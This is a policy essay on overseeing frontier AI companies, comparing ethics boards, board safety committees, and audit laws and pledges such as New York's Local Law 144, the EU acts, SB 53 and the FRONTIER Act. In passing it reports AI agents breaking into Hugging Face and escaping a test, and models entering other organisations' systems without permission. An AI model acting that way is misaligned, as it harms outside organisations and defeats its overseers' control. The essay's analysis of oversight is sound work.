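In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise fire a gun. On 2 June, days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it wanted to place such drones in schools and other public places, together with constant camera surveillance. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive to consult the board first (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned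 Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

Nine of the 12 members of Axon's board resigned, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one member who had supported it also left. This suggests that the members objected to how Axon had treated the board as well as to the drones.

Axon responded to the resignations by pausing the project, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). But it then created a new advisory council led by one of its own executives, and The Markup found no public reports from the council a year later. In December 2025, police in Canada began testing face recognition on body cameras in partnership with Axon, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Axon's chief executive called the trial "early-stage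 field research", the Daily Herald reported.

Axon's cameras went six years without face recognition, which is a real achievement for an advisory board. But the board could not make the change last, or even make Axon keep its promise to consult it. Nine members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later led the work on AI Assurance Levels.

#### Meta

The Oversight Board hears appeals from people who disagree with Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) explains that Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so could break the law. Meta can reject the Board's policy recommendations, but has to respond to them within 60 days.

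MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says Meta carried out about 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations made between 2020 and 2025. The Oversight Board's website says 60 per cent of more than 250 recommendations have been implemented or are in progress. Both figures count a small change of wording and a major change of policy equally, so neither shows how often Meta accepted advice that required it to give something up.

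The board's money goes into a trust that Meta cannot revoke, which protects the members from sudden retaliation, but not indefinitely. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Meta had extended its funding through 2028 but that the board's future was uncertain. The reported addition was $13 million, which is less than half the yearly amount Meta promised in 2024 if it is meant to cover all of 2028.

Of the three boards, only Meta's had binding powers and protected funding, and only Meta's has lasted. This is some evidence that both features help a board last, but the boards had very different jobs. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while an AI company that obeyed an order to hold back its best model could lose billions of dollars.

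### Company staff and competitors' experts

A board that excludes the company's engineers may misunderstand the system it is judging. Microsoft's internal ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups, and an outside board could do the same. Giving engineers votes is more dangerous. If two of the five members are engineers who always vote for release, the board stops an unsafe model only when the other three all vote against it, which happens 34 per cent of the time. Staff should answer questions and leave before the board deliberates.

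Engineers from competing companies are harder to fool because they know how filters fail and which reassuring test results mean little. But their employers gain if the company under review delays its product, and could learn its secrets during the review. These engineers could also be too lenient if they expect that company to judge their own next model.

Experts at the audited company's competitors have scarce knowledge, so an audit team could ask them to suggest attacks and criticise its methods before the work starts, without showing them the results. It could also recruit people who left a competitor some time ago, although they may still hold shares in it.

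### Binding or advisory?

The case for giving boards binding powers is that a company is most likely to ignore advice when following it is expensive, which may be when the advice matters most. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to be more effective, but they also expect many companies to refuse to create them. A company could still ignore a binding decision by breaking its contract with the board. The usual consequence is legal liability, and a rich company may prefer to pay.

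A board's mistakes would also do more harm if its decisions were binding. The five independent members would stop about one safe release in six. They are unelected, and someone would have to decide who supervises them. A company may speak more openly to a board that only advises.

Letting the board delay a release seems a reasonable compromise. The board could postpone a release for 30 days by simple majority and publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. The company's directors could overrule the board, but only by a recorded vote and with a public explanation. A mistaken delay would last only 30 days, and a company that ignored a good warning would have to do so publicly.

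Audit teams should not have this power, because they would then have a stake in defending the delay.

### The directors' committee

OpenAI has given a committee of directors unusually clear authority for a frontier company. Its Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models and will receive Transluce's complete findings, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

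Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. He is also willing to criticise the company publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and called the figures subjective.

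A committee with this much expertise and authority should be able to act on an audit. But its power over releases may not cover models that the company uses only internally, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test. The pool of experts is also small. METR, which now assesses OpenAI, began as a team at the research centre that Christiano founded. He will understand METR's reports better than most directors would, but he may share some of its assumptions. Members with experience of security, law or other dangerous industries would help the committee because they are likely to make different mistakes.

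The bank cares less about who sits on a committee than about what the committee does with a bad report. Directors could show how they handle one by answering every audit recommendation in writing, with either a date for the fix or a reason for refusing it. Meta's 60-day limit would be too long for a company that releases a major model every 110 days, so two or three weeks would be a better target. Problems as urgent as an unprotected copy of the weights would need a faster answer.

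## What audit laws and pledges require

A board that answers its auditors in writing does so by choice, and a later board could stop hiring auditors. Laws and public pledges can make that harder. The table compares five laws and one pledge as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who audits | Access | What is published | How often | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | An independent auditor | Data on how the tool scored or selected people | A summary of the results | Within the year before use | Fines for having no audit; none for a bad result |
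| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (very large platforms) | An independent firm that the platform pays | All relevant data and premises; answers from staff | The report and the platform's response, minus confidential material | Yearly | The platform must act on recommendations or explain why not; fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaking the Act |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (general-purpose models) | The company; under the code, usually outside evaluators too | Enough to test the model properly | A summary, where needed; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office | Around each major release, with updates | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
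| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Nobody has to | None guaranteed | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | Yearly review of the framework, by the company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (frontier models) | An outside auditor that the company retains | Set by the law | The audit results | Yearly | The results become public |
| White House accord (frontier models) | An "independent" external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Nothing required | Not specified | The company's board should see that problems are fixed; no penalty |

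Only the Illinois law requires frontier AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year. California's new rules on registering auditors don't require any AI company to hire one, and the state's Assure Act is still a bill. The laws on hiring tools and online platforms mostly concern other technology, but they have been in force long enough to show how companies respond to mandatory audits.

### New York's hiring tools

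New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law allows an employer to use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results.

If a tool recommends 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

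Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who decides that the score is one factor among several doesn't have to commission an audit or explain that decision to anyone. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or doesn't use one.

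Employers also have a reason to interpret the rules in their own favor. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to risk a city fine.

That risk has been small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

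Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that uses a tool for a year without an audit could owe more than $500,000. Even fines that large deter few employers if the city rarely looks for violations.

New York's law set a precise measure but led to few audits. A law on frontier AI can avoid part of this problem by basing its coverage on facts that a company can't easily reinterpret, such as its revenue and the computing power it used for training.

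### Yearly audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives companies much less say over whether it covers them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires their companies to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it.

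The first reports came out in late 2024. X and several other platforms received negative overall opinions, although their auditors found that they met many of their obligations. Under the Commission's auditing rules, one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 80 obligations and a 98 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would still have an 80 per cent chance of a negative opinion. Readers therefore learn far more from the findings on each obligation.

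Some of those findings are also hard to interpret. An auditor can easily check whether a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks, such as threats to elections, without defining how effective they must be. EY's reports on Google and Meta relied partly on the companies' own definitions of ambiguous terms. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones outsiders most wanted to understand.

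Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of rich platforms could gain influence over the auditors they pay. In March 2025 a coalition of European civil society groups criticised the risk assessments that the platforms had published with their audits. The coalition thought the assessments concentrated on harmful posts by users and neglected risks from the platforms' design, such as the algorithms that choose what people see.

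In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for faults including a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. X had already undergone at least one yearly audit, but the fine followed the Commission's own two-year investigation. This suggests that an audit alone may not change the behavior of a company willing to fight its regulator. The case is weak evidence about more cooperative platforms, which may have fixed problems their auditors found without outsiders noticing.

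New York's law specified exactly what auditors had to calculate, but most employers never hired an auditor. Under Europe's law, all the platforms had to hire auditors, but the auditors had to work out what some of the obligations meant.

### Laws on frontier models

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires less outside scrutiny of AI models than the Digital Services Act requires of platforms. A company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must test it, but may do the testing itself.

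The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds a requirement for outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is understandable given the shortage of auditors, but companies could come to use it routinely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

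Unlike private auditors, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model through an API or its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use that power.

#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. The largest frontier companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits before they passed the bill.

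In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and her co-authors explain the reasoning behind this approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose evidence should help legislators write better rules later. They add that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

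According to the Transparency Coalition, Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. It also requires companies to publish a safety framework, so auditors have a written policy to compare with what the company does.

Suppose the example company promises in its framework to restrict access to its weights, but an unprotected copy is on one of its 40 internal systems. Under SB 53, the company has broken its own framework and could be fined, but no outsider has to look for the copy. An auditor working under the Illinois law might find it, depending on how many systems they examine, but it would count as a failure only if the framework covered internal copies.

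### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

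- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
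- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design is sensible and close to the three lines model, with an external auditor added. The reference to hacking reflects recent incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

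The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) called it nonbinding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a decision to make self-regulation Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures.

#### The December deadlines

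The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan lists what each company has promised.

| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
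| Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then take two years over the audit.

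#### What a company could get away with

Desai argues that two companies could both keep the promise to hire an auditor, yet receive reviews with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". In her example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, reports favourably and turns out to have helped design the controls under review.

The example company could hire the firm that built its filter, ask only whether the filter is switched on, and keep the report to itself. It would still meet the deadline, but the bank would know only that an auditor exists.

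Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of audits. These would fix most of the definition problem, but a company that ignored them would still face no penalty under the accord. American regulators sometimes punish companies for breaking public promises, on the grounds that this deceived customers. It is unclear whether they could do so here, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken an accord this vague.

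#### The case for starting with a pledge

The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies keep their word, all six will have hired auditors about three months after signing. A federal law would probably take years to pass and bring into force.

Voluntary arrangements can also go further than the law. Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like its own staff's, and OpenAI brought in four outside assessors, though no American law required either company to do so. A legislature writing detailed rules in 2024 might have required only something like a yearly test through an API.

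The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord's value as a start depends largely on what the companies publish. Legislators could learn a great deal about what works from six companies trying different auditors, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish anything. If they publish only good news, Congress will know little more in a year than it does now. The companies could fix this without a new law by publishing each auditor's name, scope, access and conclusions.

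### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It has six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets out two kinds of audit.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size, over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
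| Auditor | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | Also an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and practices good enough? |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules the company can set | The same, but the security rules must be narrow |
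| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, and officials can have redactions reviewed |

The bill answers several objections to the existing laws. The government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company couldn't pass by writing a weak one. An IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't keep it from the government. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

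The penalties are also much larger than New York's. A company that refused to give an auditor access could pay up to $1 million a day. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum fine for defying such an order at $10 million a day.

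#### Weaknesses in the design

Companies would still choose and pay their auditors. The bill would partly offset this by revoking an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the company had failed to act. This would give IVOs a reason to report their doubts. But the bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a careless one would risk little beyond its licence.

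The standard that IVOs would have to apply is a bigger problem. Under the bill, a model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the example company's model should bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail at 3 per cent, an expected loss of $30 billion. No auditor can reliably tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one, and the company has an incentive to overestimate the benefits. The standard also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The company and its customers would get most of the benefits, while a catastrophe could hurt people who had never used the model.

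Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licenses the first one able to take on the work. If it never licensed one, the duty would never begin, but the yearly check on whether a company follows its own framework would still go ahead.

#### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors argue that one national standard would be better than separate state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The argument has some merit for audits, because the few qualified auditors would waste time if every state required a slightly different report.

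OpenAI supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI's support is useful, but a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one and may prefer one federal regulator to several state regulators.

The bill's national standard would stop states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets. Illinois would lose an audit requirement it has already enacted in exchange for a federal one that depends on a new office in the Commerce Department. It would be safer to keep each state's audit rule in force until the federal audits start.

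Some safety campaigners want more. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trump is an obstacle to these campaigners because he has resisted calls for new safety rules and prefers companies to police themselves.

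The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Smith thinks that November's elections could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

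### Can a mandate come before the standards?

Many people who favour audits in principle worry that nobody yet knows how to do them well enough to make them compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument about OpenAI's blueprint for federal law. It points out that the blueprint presents its duties as a list, although some can't start until others are finished. Outside audits and tests for severe risks, for example, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that experts disagree on which risks matter most and how they might arise.

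A premature mandate could lead companies to pay for audits that reveal little, customers to trust them anyway, and auditors to get used to superficial work. Europe's platform audits show signs of some of these problems.

But waiting also has risks, and standards may not appear until somebody needs them. American laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits of public companies' accounts when auditors had few agreed procedures. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory, which its auditors had never gone to look at. The following year, the profession made checking inventory in person a normal part of an audit. Standards improved after audits became compulsory, though some of the improvements came only after investors had lost money.

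Auditors can already check who is able to copy a model's weights, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether it reported its incidents. A law could require yearly audits of these things now, with published results and a regulator who repeats some of the checks, and leave the question of whether a model is safe enough until auditors have better ways to answer it. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers is close to this, and Congress could pass that part before settling how IVOs should weigh a model's benefits against the risk of a catastrophe.
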